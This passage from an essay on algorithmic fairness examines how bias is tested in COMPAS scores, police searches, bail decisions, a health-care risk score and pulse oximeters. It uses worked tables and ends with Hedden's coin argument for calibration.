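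Even a careful reader can confuse the two standards. *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart, 2022) cites ProPublica as showing a similar bias in error rates against women, but ProPublica reported a gap in predictive values. Stewart shows that removing a bias between races can make it impossible to remove the same bias between sexes. A score that is fair by race and by sex separately can still be biased against a smaller group, such as Black women.

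Arrest records may be less trustworthy for comparing races than for comparing sexes, which would be a good reason to doubt the predictive values by race. But it wouldn't justify using ProPublica's error rates for race and predictive values for sex, because the error rates use the same arrests to decide who reoffended. Downey, who calculates both measures for both comparisons, begins by calling COMPAS unfair to women and ends by asking which definition of fairness is right.

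### *State v. Loomis*

In July 2016, weeks after ProPublica's article, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to consider both sex and race in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had been sentenced for fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS had rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the formula was secret and partly because it took sex into account.

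Both sides agreed that men reoffend more often on average. The court concluded that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, and that using it "promotes accuracy" to the benefit of both defendants and the justice system. This argument supports being unbiased given the prediction. Loomis argued that accurate generalizations can still be unconstitutional, and cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The Wisconsin court didn't apply that ruling because it concerned equal protection, which Loomis had not invoked. *Manhart*, which rejected the pension surcharge even though the averages behind it were accurate, also rested on a different law.

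The court accepted the accuracy argument without knowing how COMPAS uses sex. Loomis believed it treats being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compares each offender with a reference group of the same sex. If the state was right, COMPAS ranks people within their own group, as the Employment Service did with the GATB. A woman with a score of 7 would then be risky compared with other women but less risky than a man with a 7. That would produce the pattern Downey found in Broward County, and it would make scores less comparable between the sexes, contrary to the court's reasoning. This is conjecture, because the formula is secret.

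On race, the court considered COMPAS's errors. It quoted ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants higher risk far more often than white defendants, noted that Northpointe disputed the analysis, and said it was in no position to judge the research. It required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to include a warning to judges that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk. The court did not have to decide whether race could be an input if it improved accuracy, although its argument about sex seems to apply.

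The court let judges keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

### Evaluation outside Broward County and since 2016

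States that tested COMPAS on their own populations had reached mixed conclusions by the time of *Loomis*. A 2012 study in New York found its accuracy satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review for the prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, but a 2010 study concluded that it was reliable. In that study, the general recidivism scale met the conventional standard for accuracy, but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had used COMPAS throughout its corrections department since 2012 without completing its own validation study, and the court in *Loomis* ordered that judges be told this.

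Later research has relied heavily on ProPublica's data, which Barenstein describes as perhaps the most widely used dataset in the study of algorithmic fairness. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) extended the debate to Hispanic defendants, whom most earlier work had neglected. Hamilton (2019) examined the dispute itself, treating the choice of which classification error to report as a rhetorical strategy. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* cautions that findings from one Florida county may not apply where criminal justice practices differ. The scores are also from 2013 and 2014, and the Wisconsin court warned that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

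## Police searches and bail: testing human decisions for bias

COMPAS produced a score for every defendant, but a police officer deciding whether to search a car, or a judge deciding whether to release a defendant, gives only a yes or no. The decision also often determines whether anyone learns the truth. Nobody finds out what was in a car the officer didn't search, or whether a defendant the judge kept in jail would have returned for trial.

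### Comparing searches, finds and innocent drivers

Suppose an officer stops 1,000 drivers from each of two groups, E and F. Half the drivers in each group have a 1% chance of carrying contraband, such as drugs. The other half have a 75% chance in E and a 50% chance in F. The officer can tell how risky each driver is and searches everyone whose risk is above 10%. The expected counts are these:

| | Group E | Group F |
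|---|---|---|
| Drivers searched | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Searches that find contraband | 375 of 500 (75%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Drivers without contraband who are searched | 125 of 620 (20%) | 250 of 745 (34%) |

The benchmark test compares how often officers search each group, and here the rates are equal. The outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed, compares how often searches succeed, known as the hit rate. Searches of F have a lower hit rate, which suggests that the officer searches F on weaker evidence, so by this test the officer seems biased against F. A third test compares search rates among drivers who are alike in whether they have contraband. Among those who have none, the officer searches a larger share of F than of E.

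If we treat the decision to search as a prediction, the hit rate is its positive predictive value and the last row of the table gives its false positive rate. The outcome test therefore compares drivers who received the same prediction, since all of them were searched. F is worse off on both this test and the comparison of innocent drivers, although the officer applied one standard to everybody.

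The benchmark test works here only because the groups have equal shares of suspicious drivers. In real data the shares may differ, and researchers rarely know everything an officer saw. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives the example of evasiveness. If evasive drivers are more likely to carry contraband and are more common in one group, unbiased officers will search that group more often. Researchers can use Becker's test without knowing what the officer saw, and they need outcomes only for the people who were searched. Becker's test has been widely used to study policing, lending and hiring.

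### Infra-marginality

How an officer treats marginal drivers, those only just suspicious enough to search, reveals the officer's standard. But the hit rate averages over everyone searched, including drivers far above the threshold. If a larger share of one group's searched drivers are far above it, that group's hit rate will be higher even when the threshold is the same for both groups. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. For the same reason, a calibrated score can have different predictive values in two groups when a court applies a single cut-off.

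The risks of 1%, 50% and 75% come from Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. They also show that search rates and hit rates together may not reveal which group is treated more strictly. In their example, officers search 71% of a red group and 64% of a blue group, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Both the benchmark test and the outcome test indicate discrimination against the red group. That conclusion would be correct if officers searched red drivers above a risk of 30% and blue drivers above 35%. But the same four rates could arise with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would mean discrimination against the blue group. In that case, risk would vary more among blue drivers, making it easier for officers to tell the guilty ones from the innocent.

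Such differences could easily arise in practice. For instance, innocent members of a minority who expect discrimination may act as nervously as guilty people do, which makes the innocent harder to tell from the guilty.

In 2001, Knowles, Persico and Todd tried to fix the outcome test by assuming that drivers respond to the police. If officers searched a group more because its members carried contraband more often, those members would have a reason to carry less. In the model, officers and drivers adjust to each other until every driver is marginal, and the hit rate then equals the officers' threshold. Critics replied that the model requires drivers to know exactly how likely officers are to search them.

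### Estimating the thresholds

Simoiu and colleagues instead estimate the thresholds directly, using a method called the threshold test. In their model, each driver's risk comes from a distribution whose average and spread depend on the driver's race and the police department. Officers search a driver whose risk exceeds their department's threshold for that race, and they find contraband with a probability equal to the risk. The researchers fit the distributions and thresholds to the recorded search and hit rates.

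This requires an assumption, because each combination of race and department has three unknowns (average, spread and threshold) but only two recorded rates. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. The assumption is that race and department contribute separately to the average and to the spread, so that the racial pattern of risk is similar across departments. That reduces the unknowns to 606.

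Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops from 2009 to 2014 by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments:

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers differ by only 3 percentage points, but officers seem to have required about half as much suspicion to search Black drivers as to search white drivers. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggests discrimination, but the estimated search threshold is close to the one for white drivers.

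In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test give opposite results. Officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The outcome test therefore indicates discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test indicates discrimination against Black drivers, because it estimates that officers searched them when the chance of finding contraband was above 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers. In its model, searches of Black drivers succeed more often because a larger share of Black drivers have a high risk of carrying contraband. This is plausible because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search based on seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeed unusually often.

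Some searches legally require less evidence, such as those of people on probation. When Simoiu and colleagues tried to exclude these, the thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 8% for Black drivers and 21% for Hispanic drivers, so a large gap remained. They also ran the test on days of the week and seasons instead of races and found little difference, as they should if the test works. But the records don't include the suspected offence. If officers accept weaker evidence when they suspect a serious crime, and suspect serious crimes more often when they stop Black drivers, the test could falsely indicate discrimination.

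### A test that needs only four rates

In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) object that the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of its model and that the data alone don't determine its estimates. Their robust outcome test uses only the search rates and hit rates of two groups. It indicates discrimination against a group if officers search its members more often and find contraband on them less often. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

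They prove that the test is right if one group's share of the people at each level of risk consistently rises, or consistently falls, as the risk increases. One group is then riskier in a strong sense, and if officers use the same threshold for both, it will have both the higher search rate and the higher hit rate.

Suppose officers search group M more often than group N but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. Then their threshold for searching M must be lower, whichever group is riskier. If M is riskier, a threshold at least as high as N's would have given M a hit rate at least as high as N's. If M is less risky, such a threshold would have given M a search rate no higher than N's. Either result would contradict the records.

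The assumption can fail when officers find it much easier to assess one group than the other, as with the red and blue drivers. Officers search the red group more often and with less success, so the robust test indicates discrimination against red drivers, even if the blue group has the lower threshold.

Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption on data about loans, reoffending, police stops and law students' bar exams, and found that it held approximately. They then simulated decisions with various thresholds for these populations. When the robust test gave a definite result, it was almost always right, whereas the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-makers favoured. However, the robust test misses moderate discrimination when the groups' base rates are far apart.

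Gaebler and Goel also applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. In the 2024 preprint, they found discrimination against Black people in searches by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in searches by 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test indicated that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people.

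Gaebler and Goel consider that last result implausible given earlier research, and Simoiu and colleagues say much the same about Raleigh. Implausibility is a weak reason to prefer a new test, because it means judging the method partly by whether it gives the expected answer. The theorem is a better reason, but the California records are too incomplete to check its assumption directly. In North Carolina, officers in 57 of the 100 departments searched Black drivers more often than white drivers and with less success. The threshold test indicated discrimination against Black drivers in nearly all 100, so many of its findings depend on the extra assumptions in its model.

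### Defendants at the margin

Researchers can also avoid infra-marginality by looking only at marginal cases. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang did this in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018) for Miami and Philadelphia, where bail judges are assigned to defendants almost at random. Suppose one judge releases 70% of defendants and another releases 72%. If the lenient judge releases everyone the stricter one would, any difference in their defendants' later behaviour comes from the extra 2%, who must be close to the threshold for release. If judges apply the same standard to both groups, marginal white and Black defendants should misbehave equally often.

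By this test, the judges, especially those who were inexperienced or worked part-time, were biased against Black defendants. The study also found suggestive evidence that the judges relied on stereotypes that exaggerate the danger of releasing Black defendants.

This approach assumes that judges base their decisions only on the outcome that researchers measure. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2024), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that outcome tests are logically invalid under a model that links decisions less tightly to outcomes. For example, a judge might accept more risk when a defendant has young children. If one racial group includes more such parents, its marginal defendants will be riskier even if the judge ignores race.

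A test on marginal cases also can't detect accurate statistical discrimination. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* defines racial bias as a departure from such discrimination. A judge who uses race to predict misconduct accurately and applies the same risk threshold to everyone would pass the test.

### Release rates for equally risky defendants in New York

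Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, use a definition that such a judge can fail. They ask whether judges release white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct at the same rate. Misconduct here means missing a court date or having a new arrest before the case ends. A defendant's potential is what they would actually do if released, so the definition holds the truth fixed:

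disparate impact = (1 − μ) × gap among those who would not commit misconduct + μ × gap among those who would

Each gap is the white release rate minus the Black release rate, and μ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released.

Testing bail decisions for bias is difficult because nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released. The study covers 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. Out of every 1,000 white defendants, judges released 767, of whom 204 committed misconduct, and detained the other 233. If all 1,000 had been released, the number committing misconduct would have been between 204, if none of the detained defendants did, and 437, if all of them did. For Black defendants the range is wider, from 231 to 536.

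Arnold and colleagues narrow these ranges by comparing judges. New York rotates judges between courtrooms and shifts, so chance largely determines which judge a defendant sees at a given court and time. Once researchers adjust for court and time, each judge's defendants should therefore be about equally risky on average. If a judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would approximate the rate for all defendants. No judge does this, but some release more than 90% after the adjustment. The misconduct rate among released defendants tends to rise with a judge's release rate, so Arnold and colleagues plot one against the other and extend the curve to a release rate of 100%.

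Their most cautious estimate is that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. These two figures are enough to fill in the missing counts. Without the adjustment for court and time, the arithmetic is:

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct | 346 | 436 |
| Released, among those who would | 204 (59%) | 231 (53%) |
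| Would not commit misconduct | 654 | 564 |
| Released, among those who would not | 563 (86%) | 464 (82%) |

Black defendants are less likely to be released in both comparisons. With μ at about 39%, the weighted average of the two gaps is 4.7 percentage points, compared with a total difference in release rates of 7.2 points. After adjusting for court and time, Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 points of a 6.8-point difference, or 62%, to disparate impact. Other ways of extending the curve gave 5.4 points, or 79%. By the cautious estimate, about 87% of judges released white defendants more readily than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

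The finding doesn't depend much on how one extends the curve. For the average disparity to disappear, 51.6% of Black defendants would have to be likely offenders, instead of the estimated 43.6%, if the estimate for white defendants is right. Even without extending the curve, the records of judges with a release rate of 90% imply a disparity of 4 to 7 points.

If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, the study overstates their risk and understates the disparity. The COMPAS data raise the same concern. But the result was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which this problem affects less. Missing court was also the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

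### Bias and statistical discrimination

To investigate the causes, Arnold and colleagues fitted a model in which judges see a noisy signal of each defendant's risk. The judges combine this signal with the average risk for the defendant's race, as in Kelley's formula, and release everyone whose estimated risk is below a threshold. In the model, racial bias means using different thresholds for white and Black defendants, whether because of hostility or false beliefs. Statistical discrimination comes from differences between the groups in average risk or in how informative their signals are.

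Marginal white defendants had an estimated 65% chance of misconduct and marginal Black defendants 58%, so judges accepted more risk from white defendants. The gap of 7.4 points has a standard error of 3.8, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. Black defendants also had a higher average risk and noisier signals of risk.

The effects of these causes don't simply add up to the total disparate impact, which is 4.7 points in the model. If judges eliminated their bias by releasing more Black defendants, disparate impact would become −4.2 points, so white defendants would be less likely to go free than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. If judges instead released fewer white defendants, it would become −0.6 points. The reversal happens because noisy signals help Black defendants overall by making judges rely more on the group's average risk, which is low enough for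 release.

If judges were unbiased and had equally informative signals for both races, the difference in average risk alone would still produce a disparity of 3.9 or 6.2 points. The figure depends on which group's treatment and signals the researchers changed to match the other's.

### Equal potential or equal risk

This remaining disparity illustrates the main objection to the definition, which is that judges who predicted accurately, had equally good information about everyone and applied one standard would still count as discriminating. Northpointe made a similar complaint about false positive rates. Arnold and colleagues cite Aigner and Cain as a precedent for comparing equally productive people, but Aigner and Cain didn't count every pay gap between such people as discrimination.

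Part of the answer is legal, because bail judges may not discriminate by race even if race helps predict misconduct. But the measure also includes disparities that arise when judges use a defendant's criminal record without considering race. Arnold and colleagues include these deliberately, partly because discrimination in policing may have affected the records. They think a disparity of this kind would probably be necessary to win a disparate-impact case, but perhaps not sufficient, because courts also consider alternatives that would produce less disparity.

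Arnold and colleagues also changed the cause to which they attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates, from "racial discrimination" in the abstract of the 2020 version to "disparate impact" in the 2022 abstract. The later wording is better, because a reader could easily take the earlier one to mean that judges treated otherwise identical defendants differently.

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same legal doctrine as Arnold and colleagues. Both papers rely on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. Arnold and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare people with the same actual potential, while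 Jung and colleagues compare people with the same risk, estimated from all the information available when the decision was made. The officer who searched everyone whose risk was above 10% in groups E and F would pass Jung and colleagues' test but fail Arnold and colleagues'.

Jung and colleagues applied their measure to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. A regression that adjusted for everything in the records reduced the gaps with white people to 3 or 4 points. But when Jung and colleagues adjusted only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon, the gaps were about 15 points, because the white people stopped were more likely to be armed.

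The full regression understates the disparity because it treats every recorded reason for a frisk as legitimate. For example, officers often recorded "furtive movements", which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Adjusting for this reason hides the effect of relying on it, a problem called included-variable bias. Adjusting for diplomas in *Griggs* would likewise have hidden the effect of the diploma rule.

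This study also has outcomes for only some people, because officers can't find a weapon on someone they don't frisk. Jung and colleagues estimated risk from the people whom officers did frisk, then calculated how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the conclusion. Officers found a weapon in only 1.7% of frisks. Large disparities remained even if the estimates were off by half that rate on average.

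Even someone who rejects Arnold and colleagues' definition would find the New York frisks hard to defend, because officers treated people of equal estimated risk very differently. For bail, the choice of definition matters more. Arnold and colleagues simulated quotas that set each judge's release rates by race, leaving aside whether this would be legal. The quotas almost eliminated disparate impact, but judges still accepted 1.3 to 3.9 points more risk from marginal white defendants than from marginal Black ones. Arnold and colleagues note that when average risk or the quality of the signals differs between the groups, judges can't in general remove both the average disparity between defendants with equal potential and the difference in standards at the margin.

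## Medical scores and devices: when the recorded outcome is wrong

Comparing outcomes between groups with the same prediction has often favoured existing practice. Northpointe used this comparison to defend COMPAS, and the Los Angeles pension surcharge was unbiased by it. In medicine, though, the same comparison has exposed harm to Black patients from a widely used risk score and a common hospital device.

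### A score for choosing who gets extra care

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these scores in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

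At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The software didn't use race as an input.

The problem was the outcome the software predicted. Its makers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care over the following year, as a stand-in for health needs, and it did this about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work, distrust of the health system and doctors'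 biases. The score was therefore roughly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for health, so anyone who checked it only against cost would have found little wrong.

The gap in health at equal scores doesn't by itself prove that the choice of outcome caused the gap. Black patients in the sample were sicker on average than White patients, with 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2. Because of regression to the mean, when an imperfect score ignores race, the sicker group will tend to be sicker at every score, even if the score predicts health directly.

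Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained three new scores on the same information, changing only the outcome each one predicted. When the score predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. The share rose to 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and to 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions score was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Patients in its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost score. But they accounted for 14.8% of chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the total-cost score.

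A separate simulation replaced healthier white patients above the original score's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual later health, which isn't available when a score is calculated, so choosing a better outcome to predict would probably not raise the share that far.

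Doctors made the final decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

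Predicting cost made some sense, since the programmes are partly meant to save money. Illness is also an imperfect outcome to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the aim as finding the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and they may not always be the sickest. The same paper summarizes the original finding as a lower chance of enrolment for Black patients than for white patients with equal medical need, whereas the gap in chronic conditions is between patients with the same score. Less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, which suggests that the score is biased by both measures.

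### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen saturation by shining light through part of the body, usually a finger. Melanin in the skin absorbs some of the light, which can distort the reading. Doctors can get the true level by testing blood from an artery.

In a study discussed in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared Black and white patients with similar pulse oximeter readings. They took readings of 92% to 96% and counted how often a blood test within ten minutes showed a true oxygen saturation below 88%, which doctors call occult (hidden) hypoxaemia. At the University of Michigan Hospital, this happened in 11.7% of tests on Black patients (88 of 749) and 3.6% of tests on white patients (99 of 2,778). In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%.

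In another study discussed in the same paper, Crooks and colleagues compared Covid-19 patients with similar true oxygen saturation. Among those whose true saturation was 85% to 89%, the oximeters read too high by an average of 5.8 percentage points for Asian patients, 3.9 for Black patients and 2.4 for white patients.

The two kinds of result are useful for different purposes. A doctor at the bedside sees only the reading and needs to know how likely it is that the true level is dangerously low despite that reading, while an engineer needs to know how far off the device is at a given true level.

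The rate of hidden low oxygen also depends on how sick the patients are. Suppose an oximeter is equally accurate in two wards. In both, 20% of the patients whose oxygen is truly low get a reading between 92% and 96%, as do 50% of the other patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | Truly low | Truly low, reading 92–96% | Others, reading 92–96% | Hidden low oxygen at that reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | 50 | 10 | 475 | 10 of 485 (2.1%) |
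| Ward 2 | 150 | 30 | 425 | 30 of 455 (6.6%) |

The rate is three times as high in the second ward, although the device makes the same errors in both. A racial gap as large as the one Sjoding and colleagues found could therefore arise without any bias in the device, if low oxygen were about three times as common among the Black patients. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and a measure of cardiovascular failure, which barely changed the Michigan figures, but low oxygen may still have been more common in one group than in the other.

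In one study covered by *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*, hidden low oxygen among Black patients was more common at lower readings, with a rate of 7.6% at readings of 92% to 95% and 36.0% at readings of 88% to 91%. Hospital studies also include only patients whose doctors ordered a blood test, much as police records show contraband only for drivers whom officers searched.

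Comparisons of patients at the same true oxygen level, like those from the Covid-19 patients, make it unlikely that differences in sickness explain the whole gap. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, which covered 1,061 patients, reports that oximeters read too high by an average of 4.3 points for Black children and 3.5 points for white children. The rates of hidden low oxygen were 9.6% and 5.8%, respectively. The errors had a standard deviation of 5 points in both groups. If they were normally distributed, the extra 0.8 points of average error for Black children would raise a rate of 5.8% to only about 8%. The rest of the gap could be due to chance or to differences in how sick the children were.

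Readings can also be less consistent for one group even when the average error is small. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes an analysis of about 151,000 paired readings in which the average error was +0.6 points for Black patients and −0.2 for white patients. But the standard deviations were 9.1 and 6.3 points, so large errors were more common for Black patients. Subtracting a fixed amount from every Black patient's reading would not reduce that spread.

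A doctor also can't rely on checking the device against a blood test once. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* studied patients on general wards in American veterans' hospitals. It found that even when a reading had recently matched a blood test, a later normal reading was more likely to miss low blood oxygen in Black patients than in white patients.

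*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients and that patients who have it tend to do worse. It found too little evidence for firm conclusions about whether the resulting harm differs by race.

### Testing oximeters in the laboratory

Laboratory tests avoid comparing groups that are not equally sick. Researchers lower healthy volunteers' oxygen levels in stages and compare the oximeter's readings with blood samples at each stage. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), such studies suggest that some oximeters differ in accuracy between people with light and dark skin, especially at low oxygen levels.

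The draft recommends that manufacturers test each new oximeter on at least 150 healthy adults, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone groups. It also recommends collecting at least 3,000 oximeter readings, each paired with a blood measurement, at true oxygen levels from 70% to 100%. The FDA expects some existing oximeters to meet the new criteria without significant changes, and plans to review new labels for them within 30 days.

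This design holds the true oxygen level fixed, so it measures the device's error separately from the patients' illness. But hospital patients often have other problems that affect readings, such as weak blood flow. The agency's advisers said in 2022 that such factors explain part of the difference in performance between patients with dark and light skin. An oximeter could therefore pass the laboratory test and still miss low oxygen more often in Black patients on a ward. Regulators also need hospital data, preferably broken down by device. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* points out that nearly all the recent hospital studies combined several manufacturers' oximeters, which makes it hard to tell which devices are at fault.

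The guidance is still a draft and wouldn't be binding even when final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing it is only a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Earlier voluntary guidance had a limited effect. In 2013 the FDA recommended testing on people with a range of skin tones, but Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the summaries the agency has published since 2016 for newly cleared oximeters mention race, ethnicity or skin colour. A manufacturer may have run such tests without mentioning them in the summary, but then buyers can't see the results. In a commentary described in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and other researchers welcomed the new draft but warned that it could have unintended negative consequences unless the agency refines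 it. They also noted that the first reports of the problem are nearly 40 years old.

### When the device defines the disease

Oximeter readings can also become the recorded outcome. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep, and doctors often judge its severity by counting only the disturbances that lower blood oxygen by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a study that compared this method with measurements of airflow and heart rate. The share of breathing disturbances that met the usual oxygen standard was lower in Black participants than in white ones, by 21% in one large group and 20% in another.

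Scoring by heart rate showed no comparable gap, which suggests that the oxygen-based method was missing events in Black participants. Their heart-rate scores were also associated with later cardiovascular events or death, but their oxygen-based scores had no significant association with those outcomes. Ali Azarbarzin, the study's first author, wants measurements that are accurate for everyone and doesn't propose different diagnostic thresholds by race. Until such measurements are available, a researcher who treats oxygen-based severity as the truth will include the oximeter's error in any test of another predictor.

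### Passing both checks with a bad record

Both senses of "unbiased" depend on the true outcome, but in practice researchers use a recorded one, such as medical costs in place of illness or rearrest in place of reoffending. If the records miss more cases in one group, a biased score can pass either check.

Suppose 1,000 patients in each of two groups, J and K, get a risk score based on their medical records. In J, 200 people are ill and the records show all of them. In K, 300 people are ill, but 100 of them rarely see a doctor, so they have no diagnosis and nothing in their records that would raise their scores. In both groups, the score flags 160 of the 200 people recorded as ill and 40 of the 800 others. It flags none of the 100 undiagnosed people in K.

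Suppose also that a better score flags 80% of all the ill people in K, diagnosed or not, and 5% of the healthy ones. Its results in J are the same as the original score's.

| | J, either score | K, original score | K, better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, from the records | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate, from the records | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| Positive predictive value, from the records | 80% | 80% | 58% |
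| True false negative rate | 20% | 47% | 20% |
| True false positive rate | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| True positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 87% |

According to the records, the original score has the same error rates and predictive values in both groups. An imperfect score can pass both checks here only because the missing diagnoses make both base rates look like 20%. In truth, the score misses 47% of ill people in K and 20% in J. Among unflagged people, 17.5% are ill in K and 5% in J, so the score is biased against K in both senses.

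The better score has equal true error rates across groups, but the records make it seem to flag too many healthy people in K. A hospital that trusted the records would reject the score or raise K's cut-off until the apparent gap disappeared.

Further analysis of these records could not reveal the mistake, because the original score produces identical tables for J and K. Someone has to measure the outcome in a way that doesn't share the error, as the blood tests did for oximeters and the heart-rate scores did for sleep apnoea. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure health as well as cost because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results. But their count of chronic conditions included only those a doctor had diagnosed. If doctors missed more conditions in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the one they reported.

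## Hedden's coin example and the case for calibration

Error rates can differ between groups even when the records are perfect and nobody could make better predictions. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses such a case to argue that equal error rates, and nearly every other statistical criterion, are not requirements of fairness. Calibration within groups is the only criterion he considers that the case does not rule out.

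### People, coins and rooms

Everyone in a population receives a random coin and then goes to a randomly chosen room, A or B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads. The predictor uses the number on a person's coin as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

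Hedden chooses these coins and assumes that they land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | People | Heads | Tails | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, label 0.75 | 12 | 9 | 3 | Heads |
| Room A, label 0.125 | 8 | 1 | 7 | Tails |
| Room B, label 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 4 | Heads |
| Room B, label 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | Tails |

The base rate is 50% in both rooms. In each room, ten people have coins that land tails. The predictor wrongly expects heads for three of them in room A and four in room B, so the false positive rates are 30% and 40%. The other criteria fail too:

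| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct predictions of tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

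Unequal base rates cannot explain these gaps. They arise because the coins in room A are further from the cut-off and so easier to predict, the same feature that distorts hit rates in police searches. Hedden's argument is then:

1. A criterion is necessary for fairness only if every fair predictor meets it.
2. The coin predictor is fair.
3. The coin predictor violates every criterion on the list except calibration within groups.
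4. Therefore, none of the criteria it violates is necessary for fairness.

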